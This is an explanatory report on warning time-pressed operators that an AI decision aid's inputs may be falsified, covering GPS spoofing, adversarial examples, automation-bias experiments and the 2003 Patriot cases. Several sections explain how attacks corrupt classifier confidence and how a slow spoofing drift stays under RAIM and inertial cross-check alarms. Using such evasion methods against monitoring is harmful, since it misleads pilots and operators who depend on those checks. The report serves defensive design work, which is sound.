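# Warning operators that an AI decision aid's inputs may have been manipulated, when time is short

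## Decision aids, manipulated inputs and the problem of warning

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a classification, an alert, a ranking or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Pilots, air traffic controllers, military staff and network defenders use such aids, often with only seconds or minutes to act. Opponents can falsify the data the aids use. A warning of manipulation tells the operator that the data may have been falsified.

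In March 2024, an American Airlines Boeing 777 was crossing Pakistan at 32,000 feet, higher than any mountain, when a cockpit alert blared "pull up!", the command to climb away from terrain. Tangel and FitzGerald (2024), in *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials*, traced the alert to counterfeit satellite navigation signals, which give an aircraft's systems a false position. The captain, Dan Carey, knew the alert was wrong, but said that the same alert during an engine failure could be extremely dangerous.

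The ground proximity warning system behind that alert is a decision aid. It compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain, and the pilots decide whether to climb. In a control tower, software flags aircraft whose paths are about to conflict. A military targeting cell may use a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, to mark probable weapons in surveillance footage for an analyst to confirm. In a cyber operations room, a detection system ranks network events by how much each resembles an intrusion, and an analyst works down the list. These people mostly see the aid's output rather than the raw input, which they may have no time to look at.

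### How an opponent falsifies an input

A manipulated input is data that an opponent has falsified or altered so that the aid, or its user, draws a wrong conclusion. Spoofing, the cause of the alert over Pakistan, means sending counterfeit signals that a receiver accepts as real. Jamming drowns the real signals in noise. The airlines' trade association, IATA, considers spoofing the greater safety risk. According to its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), crews usually notice jamming at once because the satellite position drops out, whereas spoofing leaves a position on the display, sometimes with no cockpit warning. This also makes spoofing harder to count. IATA recorded about 1.5 million losses of GPS signal in some 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025, but in February 2026 it was still developing a measure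 for spoofing.

Altered images and objects can fool classifiers. David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, collected some well-known examples in an essay for IEEE Spectrum whose latest references date from 2018. Changes to individual pixels led a classifier to label a turtle as a rifle, and a few pieces of tape could make an autonomous vehicle speed through a stop sign. Such changes rarely mislead people, so Danks recommended keeping a person in the loop who could spot the error. But he noted that surveillance systems take in more data than people can examine, and that some process images on the sensor and may not keep the original. Even when the original is kept, the operator may not have time to look at it.

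Other evidence also gives reason to doubt that the person will catch the error. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, review evidence that people on tight deadlines tend to follow the AI, and they cite work on altered inputs that deceive hurried humans as well as machines. They also looked for research that considers the attack, the aid and the user together. Of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples, the technical name for such altered inputs, they judged that nine engaged meaningfully with human factors. Their keyword and similarity filters may have missed some, but they would have to have missed a great many for such research to be common.

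An opponent can also insert false data into a feed, the stream of reports that an aid receives from other machines. An intruder who can write to a network's logs can add or remove the entries that an analyst's ranking depends on. Sometimes the false data comes from a legitimate sender. Many aircraft broadcast their own satellite-derived position, so a spoofed aircraft may report the wrong position over a link that is working properly. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), produced by 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials, lists wrong positions on controllers' screens among the risks. Attackers also target voice and data links. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, published in November 2026 by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, states that cyberattacks on air traffic communications systems, including spoofing and jamming,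 have delayed flights and put safety at risk.

### Why a manipulation differs from a fault

Decision aids have always received bad data from broken sensors, and engineers have good methods for handling it, but those methods work poorly against deliberate manipulation. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, explained why with a phrase from Anderson and Roger Needham, who called the security engineer's job "programming Satan's computer". Secure software has to survive an intelligent adversary who wants it to fail "in the worst possible way at the worst possible time", whereas reliable software has to survive random errors.

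Aviation's safeguard against bad satellite data can miss deliberate manipulation. Receivers run a check called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). In its traditional form, the receiver calculates its position repeatedly, leaving out a different satellite each time. If one of those positions differs clearly from the rest and fits its remaining signals much better, the omitted satellite is probably faulty. RAIM can catch spoofing that affects only one or a few signals this way. But if every signal is counterfeit, the signals agree with one another, all the calculations give much the same position, and no satellite stands out. OPSGROUP points out that RAIM's designers never meant it to deal with a complete set of false signals.

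Model confidence should therefore be kept separate from input integrity. Model confidence is the probability the aid assigns to its answer being right, assuming its input is sound. Input integrity is how far the input can be trusted to be what it appears to be. Suppose a classifier reports 98% confidence, and there is a 70% chance that its input is sound. If manipulation always produces a wrong answer, the chance that the classifier is right is 0.98 × 0.70, or about 69%, but the display still reads 98%. NBAA (2024), the US business aviation association, quoted a speaker who made the same point about navigation, saying that the data is incorrect "but still considered valid" by the aircraft's systems. RTÉ's *Why planes are getting 'lost' due to GPS spoofing and jamming* (April 2026) describes the result as "confident but inaccurate".

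Cross-checking instruments is less useful against a false GPS signal than against a fault in one instrument, which usually makes that instrument disagree with the others. OPSGROUP counted at least 16 essential aircraft systems that depend on GPS. When several of them receive the same false signal, their agreement is no evidence that any of them is right. A useful check needs a source that the opponent has not manipulated, such as a ground-based radio beacon.

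False data can also remain in a satellite receiver after the aircraft has left the spoofed area, because the receiver stores information about each satellite's orbit. The position looks correct while the receiver uses other satellites, but the errors return an hour or more later, as the satellites with false entries rise above the horizon. OPSGROUP considers this scenario plausible and cites a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on August 1, 2024, which encountered spoofing early on and showed an erratic track for the whole journey. The track is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

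Unlike a failing component, an opponent can choose when to act. Fan and colleagues simulated a series of decisions in which a user's trust in an aid rose and fell with its record. They found that a few attacks made when reliance was high could have more influence than a larger number of attacks. The experiment modelled trust and had no human participants, so it shows that the strategy is possible but provides little evidence about the size of the effect.

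Civil aviation is an odd source of evidence on this point because the airliners affected are bystanders. Militaries mostly aim their spoofing at drones and missiles, and OPSGROUP found no example of a direct, targeted attack on a civilian aircraft. An attacker trying to mislead Carey's crew would presumably have chosen an approach in cloud rather than a cruise at 32,000 feet, where the falsehood was obvious. Military users should expect deception that is harder to detect because, as Danks argued in IEEE Spectrum, armed forces will use these systems where the other side has the time, energy and ability to prepare it.

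Finally, an opponent adapts to the defence. OPSGROUP observed spoofing locations and patterns changing as often as weekly or even daily. It expected receivers that use more satellite systems and frequencies to be protected only briefly, until spoofers changed their transmitter settings. A detector's record against past attacks is therefore weaker evidence of its future performance than a similar record against mechanical faults would be.

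### What a warning can get right and wrong

A warning that an aid's input may have been manipulated is easy to confuse with the aid's own output, such as the terrain alert "Pull up". Cockpits have often lacked warnings of manipulation. The European Space Agency's JASPER project is developing a system that will recognise suspicious satellite signals and alert the pilots, according to Spider's Web's *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (2026). Meanwhile, crews often have to work out for themselves that something is wrong and pass the warning on. Franklin's *GNSS Phraseology* (2026) sets out the words that Europe's aviation safety agency recommends for telling a controller about suspected spoofing.

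A warning of manipulation has four possible outcomes:

| | Input manipulated | Input sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning given** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning** | Miss | Correct rejection |

Over Pakistan, the terrain system produced a false alarm about terrain. A warning of spoofing at the same moment would have been a hit.

How often each outcome occurs depends partly on the base rate, which is how often inputs are manipulated in a given place and period. This rate varies widely. OPSGROUP put spoofing at about 1,500 flights a day in the summer of 2024, up from 300 earlier that year, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told Tangel and FitzGerald that it knew of no spoofing in the United States. Hunt, in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, reported in April 2026 that GPS interference affected around 900 flights a day, mostly near the Middle East,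 the Black Sea and the Baltic. That figure covers interference generally, so it does not show that spoofing has declined. The base rate affects a warning's predictive value, which is the share of warnings that are true, so a detector with the same settings could have a high predictive value over the Black Sea and a very low one over Kansas.

Operators respond to a warning system in two ways. Compliance means acting when the system warns, and reliance means assuming all is well when it does not. False alarms mainly give people a reason to comply less, and misses give them a reason to rely less. The terms need care when the warning is about manipulation, because complying with it usually means no longer trusting a different machine. Reliance also carries a risk, because once a cockpit has a spoofing warning, its silence starts to seem like proof that the position is good, and the crew may check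 less than they did before it was installed.

Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or its silence, when other available information shows it to be wrong. Industry officials told Tangel and FitzGerald that some pilots have climbed needlessly on false terrain alerts. Those climbs shouldn't all be attributed to bias, since crews learn to obey that alert immediately and some manufacturers' instructions are strict about it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed. Fan and colleagues cite studies in which people who had seen an aid make a few conspicuous mistakes hesitated to use it on later tasks. An attack can therefore do harm after it ends, because operators may distrust an aid that is working properly again.

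Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response after many warnings, especially false ones. Crews told OPSGROUP about "spoofing fatigue", saying, "We see this all the time now, so we stop reporting".

The decision window is the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment when a decision can still help. Provenance is the record of where data came from and what has been done to it since, which may let someone judge a suspect input within that window. A fallback is a way of working without the suspect input. A warning is of little use unless a fallback already exists. For example, Hunt reports that Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 while the airport improved its ground-based landing systems.

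### The dilemma

Without a warning, the operator remains deceived. In September 2023, a false signal nearly sent a private Embraer jet into Iran without clearance, on a course that OPSGROUP says was close to an active missile base. OPSGROUP attributes such wrong turns to the lack of a clear indication of spoofing, and notes that crews often learned of the error only when a controller told them. Issuing fewer warnings would mean accepting some incidents like this.

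Warning operators often has drawbacks too, and they are already evident in aviation. Spoofing sets off terrain alerts so often that crews distrust them and react late, according to OPSGROUP. Some crews also reported missing valid and important warnings among the many messages that spoofing produces. In preflight briefings, pilots may be told to ignore a false "pull up" or to switch off certain features, and one commercial pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes silence the terrain alarm altogether. A false alert can be expensive even when nobody is hurt. A Boeing 737 spent a week on the ground after one near Tel Aviv in July 2025, according to RNT Foundation's *"PULL UP, PULL UP!" yet again* (2025).

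These accounts come from crew reports, interviews and a voluntary survey. They show that pilots delay, miss and disable warnings, but they do not show how often. They also mostly concern terrain alarms and other cockpit messages, so applying them to a dedicated spoofing warning is an inference. The inference seems fair because a spoofing warning would compete for the same crew's attention during the same busy minutes, and every false one would give the crew another reason to discount the next. The FAA's 2026 guide, which Hunt quotes, cautions that trust in flight-deck systems "can be difficult to regain" after crews have lost it.

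## How operators under time pressure use a machine's advice

A warning of manipulation makes operators rely less on the aid. That helps people who follow the aid too readily but harms people who already ignore good advice, so a designer has to know which error the intended users make. Legal and ethical authors writing on military AI mostly assume that users follow it too readily. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, complains that scholars repeat this assumption so often, and with so little evidence, that it may become conventional wisdom. Three large experiments now offer evidence on this assumption, but their results conflict.

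### Three experiments on military decisions

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of the wing tips. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

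People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received a recommendation. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% towards the middle of the scale, and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

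The curve measures reliance rather than error, because it includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing between the two possible answers would average 2.5. They therefore had little to lose by following the advice.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To distinguish errors from changes of mind, they looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful viewer could verify the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the comparison group in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because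 they include rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The same paper reports that both groups rejected right advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Algorithm aversion therefore seems far more common than automation bias, but these figures can't be taken at face value. The cadets' 44.4% is 229 rounds out of 516. Advice was right in about half of the 516, so cadets would have turned down right advice almost nine times in ten, and would have finished those rounds far less accurate than if they had tossed a coin. The count probably includes every round in which a cadet kept the same answer after right advice, even when that answer was already right and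 the AI agreed with it. This seems a more serious problem than the one Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge, which is that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. It doesn't affect the finding that cadets resist wrong advice better than civilians, but it leaves the finding on aversion of little use to a designer.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, matched real targeting conditions more closely. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of an AI targeting system in two experiments. The researchers found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" and, according to Shereshevsky, no evidence of automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human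 intelligence officers than from the machine, especially when the strike would cause high collateral damage. Giving them more detailed information removed this difference.

The comparison between the two sources shows that these personnel deferred to the machine no more than they deferred to an officer. It doesn't show whether the strikes they rejected should have gone ahead, so approving fewer strikes when a machine recommends them isn't necessarily aversion in the strict sense. The effect of added detail is less reassuring where an opponent may have falsified the input. An aid usually draws its explanation from the same data as its recommendation, so the extra detail could make a false target more convincing.

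### Why the results differ

The stakes explain some of the difference. A wrong answer about a pictured aircraft had no consequences for the participant, whereas participants in the Israeli scenarios had to decide whether to approve killing people, sometimes with civilians nearby. Fairly direct support for this explanation comes from within the same study, where the preference for human sources grew as collateral damage increased.

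Blame may also affect whether operators follow a machine's advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite psychological research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. An officer who approves a strike on a machine's recommendation risks blame if it goes wrong, and refusing is usually safer for the officer. A missile-defence crew is in nearly the opposite position, because holding fire may kill people on its own side. This explanation is plausible, but none of the three studies set out to test it by varying who would take the blame.

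The cadets also did better than the public in the practice rounds, getting 77% right against 52%, and scored much higher on knowledge of AI. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the young civilians. That is encouraging for anyone designing a warning, because a warning is also a statement about how far to trust an aid. It is harder to say whether West Point's teaching produced the difference. The cadets were 72% male and the civilians 43%, and the civilians answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that the gap in time doesn't matter because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. But people's readiness to take advice from an AI could have changed a good deal in those years.

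Answering a survey is also different from making decisions in a war. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete their survey and received a bonus worth 0.1% of their course points. A reader commenting on Schneier's post asked whether the Israeli personnel behaved differently because researchers were watching. The reader pointed to reports that operators in Gaza took as little as 20 seconds to approve suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected combatants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If they are right, operators who seem to defer to a machine are partly obeying a rule, which a survey of individuals would not detect.

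### What shortage of time changes

None of these studies isolates the effect of time pressure. In the harder rounds of the aircraft task, Horowitz and Kahn limited time but also hid more of the aircraft.

There is a good theoretical reason to expect time pressure to matter. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained automation bias largely by attention. People have to divide limited attention among several tasks, and when a machine is nearly always right, they have a reason to focus on their other tasks. When the machine is eventually wrong, the operator may not have looked at the instrument that would have exposed the error. Parasuraman and Manzey found this bias in experts as well as novices. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, added that some people do look and still go wrong, because they either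 discount the contradictory reading or see it without taking it in.

On this account, an operator who is short of time will drop the cross-check early because the aid has already supplied an answer, and will drop it more readily when the aid is better. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

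In some experiments, researchers have directly observed how people check an aid's advice. Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support in a Visual Search Task*, had people search simulated medical images. Participants who had an aid and little time searched less of the image, but their accuracy did not drop because the aid was highly reliable.

Rieger and Manzey also ran two luggage-screening experiments, published in 2022, in which people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray. In one experiment the aid gave its advice before the inspection, and time pressure reduced performance whether or not people had the aid. In the other the advice came afterwards, and time pressure reduced performance only among people without the aid. Salatino, Prével and colleagues note in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*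 (2025) that the participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. That alone doesn't show that time pressure increased the agreement, since performance can fall simply because people see less of the X-ray.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, directly measured overreliance, their term for agreement with wrong advice. Participants played doctors to sick aliens, using a set of rules to choose each alien's medicine. Some saw an AI recommendation with an explanation before they decided, some saw it only after giving a first answer, some had a mixture, and some had no AI. The main experiment, with 316 people, used a timer for 20 minutes in half of the design and no timer in the other half. Under the timer, people decided faster and overrelied more when the advice came first than in the other arrangements.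 This pattern did not appear without the timer.

They attribute this to anchoring. People start from the first answer they see, and adjusting away from it takes effort, so when time is short they stop too soon. The order in which answers arrive therefore matters a great deal, and in most cockpits and control rooms the aid's answer comes first. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off in five-minute blocks. People who had worked under the timer behaved much the same after it was switched off. Operators may likewise carry habits from busy periods into quiet ones.

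Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to study a problem from the time they had to make a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. People followed the AI more when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of the initial viewing time depended on the task.

The two results fit together if people under time pressure mostly keep whatever answer they already hold. Participants in the experiment by Cao and colleagues generally stuck to their first responses, and revising a response takes time. When the AI's advice comes first, the answer people keep is the AI's. This is an inference across two different tasks, but it implies a problem for warnings of manipulation. Such a warning normally reaches an operator who has already accepted the aid's assessment, and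 the less time remains, the less likely the operator is to revise it.

More recent experiments have had mixed results on whether time pressure leads people to accept a machine's errors. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* (2024), participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. According to a summary by Salatino and colleagues, participants with 12 seconds to decide detected fewer of the automation's errors than those with 25.

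In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both photographs were of the same person. After answering, participants saw a simulated recognition system's answer and could change their own. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Participants changed their answers in 17.7% of the 2-second trials and 14.8% of the 10-second trials, so time pressure increased their use of the aid.

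When the system was wrong, its verdict reduced accuracy by 44% in the 2-second trials, 45% in the 5-second trials and 31% in the 10-second trials. The differences between time limits were not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each limit, so Hua and colleagues rightly leave open whether time pressure had an effect. The effect of people's own certainty was clearer. When the system's verdict was wrong, they changed their answer in 33% of the trials where they had called it a guess and in under 7% of those where they had been definite.

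Salatino and colleagues are among the few to have tested military personnel under a time limit. In their study, 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators who had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, sometimes with a recommendation from an AI. They report that the type of scenario affected how often participants attacked, but report no such effect for time pressure or AI advice. Participants did feel less responsible with the AI, rating their responsibility at 69 on average, compared with 75 when they decided alone, on a scale from −100 to 100. Ratings were also slightly lower at 4 seconds than at 15. Salatino and colleagues take this as support for the idea that pressure leads to overreliance. The support is weak because feeling less responsible for a decision is different from making a worse one, and they give no figures for how often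 participants followed wrong advice.

There is reasonably good evidence that time pressure makes people use an aid more when they see its advice before making their own judgment. The evidence that time pressure makes them accept more of the aid's errors comes mainly from Swaroop and colleagues and from Tatasciore and Loft.

Relying more on a reliable machine is sensible when time is short and unaided judgment gets worse. In the face-matching experiment, people were right 65% of the time alone and 79% with the aid, while the aid alone was right 92% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it. A falsified input makes the aid unreliable without changing the display, and the same habit then leads the operator into error. None of these experiments included an opponent who could falsify the inputs.

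### The Patriot cases of 2003

The best-known field example comes from Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, and also involved no deception by an opponent. Patriot tracks objects by radar and classifies them as friendly, unknown or hostile. Depending on its mode, it either identifies threats for the crew to engage or fires by itself unless someone stops it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In the other, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system.

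Having a person involved in the decision did not prevent this. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track.

Time pressure had shaped the crews' habits long before the day. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default and noted that ballistic missiles leave very little time for decisions. Critics said that training consisted of rote drills and gave little practice in judgment. Patriot had also performed well in the 1991 Gulf War, at least by the accounts of the time. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote an analysis that describes the resulting habit as "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". This habit made some sense against ballistic missiles, but the people who died were in aircraft.

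These cases can't show how much of the error was due to lack of time. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found a chain of human and machine failures. It criticised the operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software.

The US Navy ran a very similar system, Aegis, but left more of the judgment to its sailors. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. Operators in both services were under extreme stress, but the Navy crew disregarded a correct machine, while the other service's operators wrongly trusted theirs. The services' own rules and training probably had much to do with the difference.

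Such rules can also determine how operators act when they are in doubt. A 1991 Navy training manual told crews that equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might malfunction, but that they should assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct reply did not come. If warned that an identification signal was suspect, a crew following that rule might become more likely to fire.

### What to measure before drawing a display

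The designer needs results from the people who will use the aid, doing their own task within their real decision window. The simplest test takes a first answer from each user, then shows the aid's advice, then takes a final answer. Only rounds in which the advice contradicts the first answer reveal anything about the direction of error:

| | Advice wrong | Advice right |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer right** | Switching shows automation bias | Aid agrees, nothing to learn |
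| **First answer wrong** | Aid agrees, nothing to learn | Keeping the answer suggests algorithm aversion |

Each rate should be calculated only from the cases in its own cell. Combining cells produces figures like the 44% for West Point, where agreement with the aid is probably counted as rejection.

Asking people for an answer before they see the advice also changes how they use it. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work in which being asked first made people less inclined to follow wrong advice. A second group should therefore see the advice exactly when they would on the job, and a third should work without the aid, to show how many of the errors people would have made anyway.

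How operators respond when the aid gives no alert should be tested separately, since a manipulated input may well produce none. The West Point experiment could not measure this form of automation bias. In some rounds of the test, the aid should show nothing unusual while another instrument shows a problem.

The designer should vary the time before the advice and the time after it separately, since Cao and colleagues found different effects for each. It also helps to record what people look at, because an operator who never looks at the independent instrument needs a different display from one who looks at it and disbelieves it. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) hid the X-ray image and made participants uncover it with a mouse, which showed how much they had inspected before deciding. Eye tracking could measure this in a simulator.

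The test has to contain enough errors by the aid. Suppose users give up a right answer after wrong advice 31% of the time when unhurried and 45% when hurried, which is roughly the pattern in the face-matching data. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the designer would need about 190 cases at each time limit in which the user has the right answer and the aid gives wrong advice, assuming the cases are independent. Adding participants or lengthening sessions is a better way to get these cases than making the aid err more often, which would be quicker but would teach people to distrust the aid, as repeated false alarms do.

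People differ in how much they rely on an AI, and averages can hide this. In pilot studies by Swaroop and colleagues, many people said that they either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily, and in both main experiments a person's overreliance in the first half predicted their overreliance in the second. If operators follow a fifth of the AI's wrong recommendations, everyone may be fooled occasionally, or one operator in five may nearly always follow the AI.

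## Deciding whether an input is suspect

Most classifiers already output a confidence score, so the simplest warning would be a message that appears whenever the score drops. This would miss many falsified inputs, because a classifier can assign high confidence to a false input and an opponent can attack the score itself. Designers therefore look for evidence from other sources, such as a second sensor, physical limits, a cryptographic check on the sender, or a separate program trained to recognise altered data.

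### Confidence under attack

A classifier's confidence usually comes from its softmax scores, one number for each category, adding up to one. Engineers can calibrate these scores so that answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, but the calibration holds only for inputs like those used to calibrate them. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to find the corners of a runway in a camera image and to estimate its own uncertainty about each corner. The estimates were well calibrated on their runway images, but the researchers chose not to rely on them alone because the network could give badly wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar images.

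Deliberate alterations to an input can make a model more confident as it becomes less accurate. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports attacks on CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text, across 16 datasets. The attacks changed each colour value by at most one step in 255. On most of the datasets, CLIP's accuracy and measured uncertainty both fell, so a warning triggered by low confidence would have appeared less often as errors became more common.

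An attacker can also corrupt a decision aid's confidence without changing its answers. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, altered images so that a classifier became less sure of its right answers and more sure of its wrong ones. The answers did not change, so one classifier, EfficientNet, kept its accuracy of 77.7%. When the attack used full knowledge of the classifier, a user who kept only the most confident 20% of its answers would have received almost nothing but errors.

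The attack also worked without access to the classifier's internals, using other networks as stand-ins. Galil and El-Yaniv measured the error rate among the answers a user would keep at each possible confidence cut-off, then averaged these rates. For EfficientNet, the average rose from 7% to 30%. The classifier was wrong only 22% of the time overall, so the user would have done better to ignore confidence. The attacker must know, or guess well, which answers are wrong. That is an obstacle for someone attacking images in bulk, but an opponent who has planted a decoy knows what it is.

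Small alterations to an input can make uncertainty estimates misleading even in Bayesian networks, which average over many plausible versions of a model. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, trained one on handwritten digits and tested it on both digits and letters. Its uncertainty was low for digits and high for letters, which it had never seen, but small alterations nearly removed the difference. They found it easier to raise the network's uncertainty than to lower it. Tag, van Berkel and colleagues (2022), in *DDoD*, had already described how an opponent could make ordinary inputs look doubtful so that human reviewers have too many to handle.

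A classifier's confidence can still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones under attack. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports an attack that reduced a specially trained classifier's accuracy from 85% to 54%. When one of its right answers was compared with one of its wrong answers, the right one still had higher confidence 78% of the time. However, that attack targeted the answers, and Galil and El-Yaniv found that this kind of training gave little protection when they targeted the confidence. A designer can reasonably treat low confidence as one clue among several that an input is suspect, but high confidence shouldn't cancel a warning based on other evidence.

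### Comparing sensors

A cross-check compares two measurements of the same thing and calculates how much they disagree, given the error expected in each. RAIM, a satellite receiver's check on itself, does this within a single instrument. In residual-based RAIM, the receiver calculates a position from all its signals, works out how far each satellite should be from that position, and subtracts this from the distance it measured. It divides each difference, or residual, by its expected error, squares the results and adds them up. When nothing is wrong, the total for eight satellites and four unknowns (three coordinates and the error of the receiver's clock) averages 4 and exceeds 18.5 about once in a thousand checks.

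Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, describe mathematically what this test misses. Let H be the matrix that converts a change in position and clock error into changes in the measured distances. If a spoofer adds Hb to the distances, where b is any displacement, the calculated position moves by b but the residuals don't change, so lowering the alarm threshold doesn't help.

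A receiver can also compare its satellite measurements with those of an inertial navigation system, which tracks position by adding up measured acceleration and rotation. A spoofer cannot falsify the inertial system directly because it uses no radio signals. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment that exposed three phones to a strong spoofing signal. In all three, the disagreement between satellite and inertial measurements reliably exceeded the threshold.

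Airliners make similar comparisons, but *GNSS RFI* (Murphy, 2026), a Boeing presentation on interference with satellite navigation, states that these cross-checks were designed for signal failures and that their effectiveness against spoofing is "unquantified". It also states that "misleading guidance without annunciation is possible", meaning that the displays can guide the crew wrongly without any message to warn them. Some systems cross-check less than others, and many functions use the satellite date and time without checking them.

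Boeing has also measured how often interference occurs, using monitoring software on 886 of its 777s and 787s. The software recorded a GPS event on 90,532 of 305,510 flights between June 2024 and May 2025, or about 30%. Of the affected flights, 72% lost GPS, 19% had position errors and 9% had date or time errors. The software recognises position errors by symptoms such as a shift in position or altitude, so these figures probably leave out some of the smoothest deceptions.

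### A drift that stays under the limit

Suppose a navigation system compares its satellite and inertial positions once a second, and in normal conditions the difference has an expected spread (standard deviation) of 10 metres. The system raises an alarm if the difference is more than five times that spread, or 50 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution and are independent from one second to the next, this produces about one false alarm in 20 days of continuous use.

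An inertial position gets steadily less accurate unless corrected, so after each comparison the system moves it a tenth of the way towards the satellite position. Real systems use a Kalman filter, which calculates the size of the correction from the expected errors and also corrects velocity. The simple version has the same weakness.

If a spoofer suddenly moves the satellite position by 200 metres, the result is 20 and the alarm sounds at once. If the false position moves away at 10 metres per second, the difference passes 50 metres in the seventh second. A drift of half a metre per second produces these figures, leaving out random error:

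| Time since spoofing began | Error in satellite position | Difference from inertial position | Difference ÷ expected spread (alarm above 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.05 |
| 10 seconds | 5 m | 3.3 m | 0.33 |
| 1 minute | 30 m | 5.0 m | 0.50 |
| 10 minutes | 300 m | 5.0 m | 0.50 |
| 1 hour | 1,800 m | 5.0 m | 0.50 |

Every second, the spoofer adds half a metre to the difference between the false position and the inertial position, and the correction removes a tenth of that difference. The two effects cancel out at 5 metres, so the difference stops growing while the inertial position keeps following the false one. With random error included, the chance of an alarm at some point during the hour is about 1.2%, compared with 0.2% in an hour without spoofing.

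Leaving the inertial position uncorrected would keep the spoofer from contaminating it, but its own errors would then build up, and the expected spread would have to grow with them. If the spread after an hour is 1 kilometre, a difference of 1.8 kilometres is 1.8 times the spread, which still does not raise an alarm.

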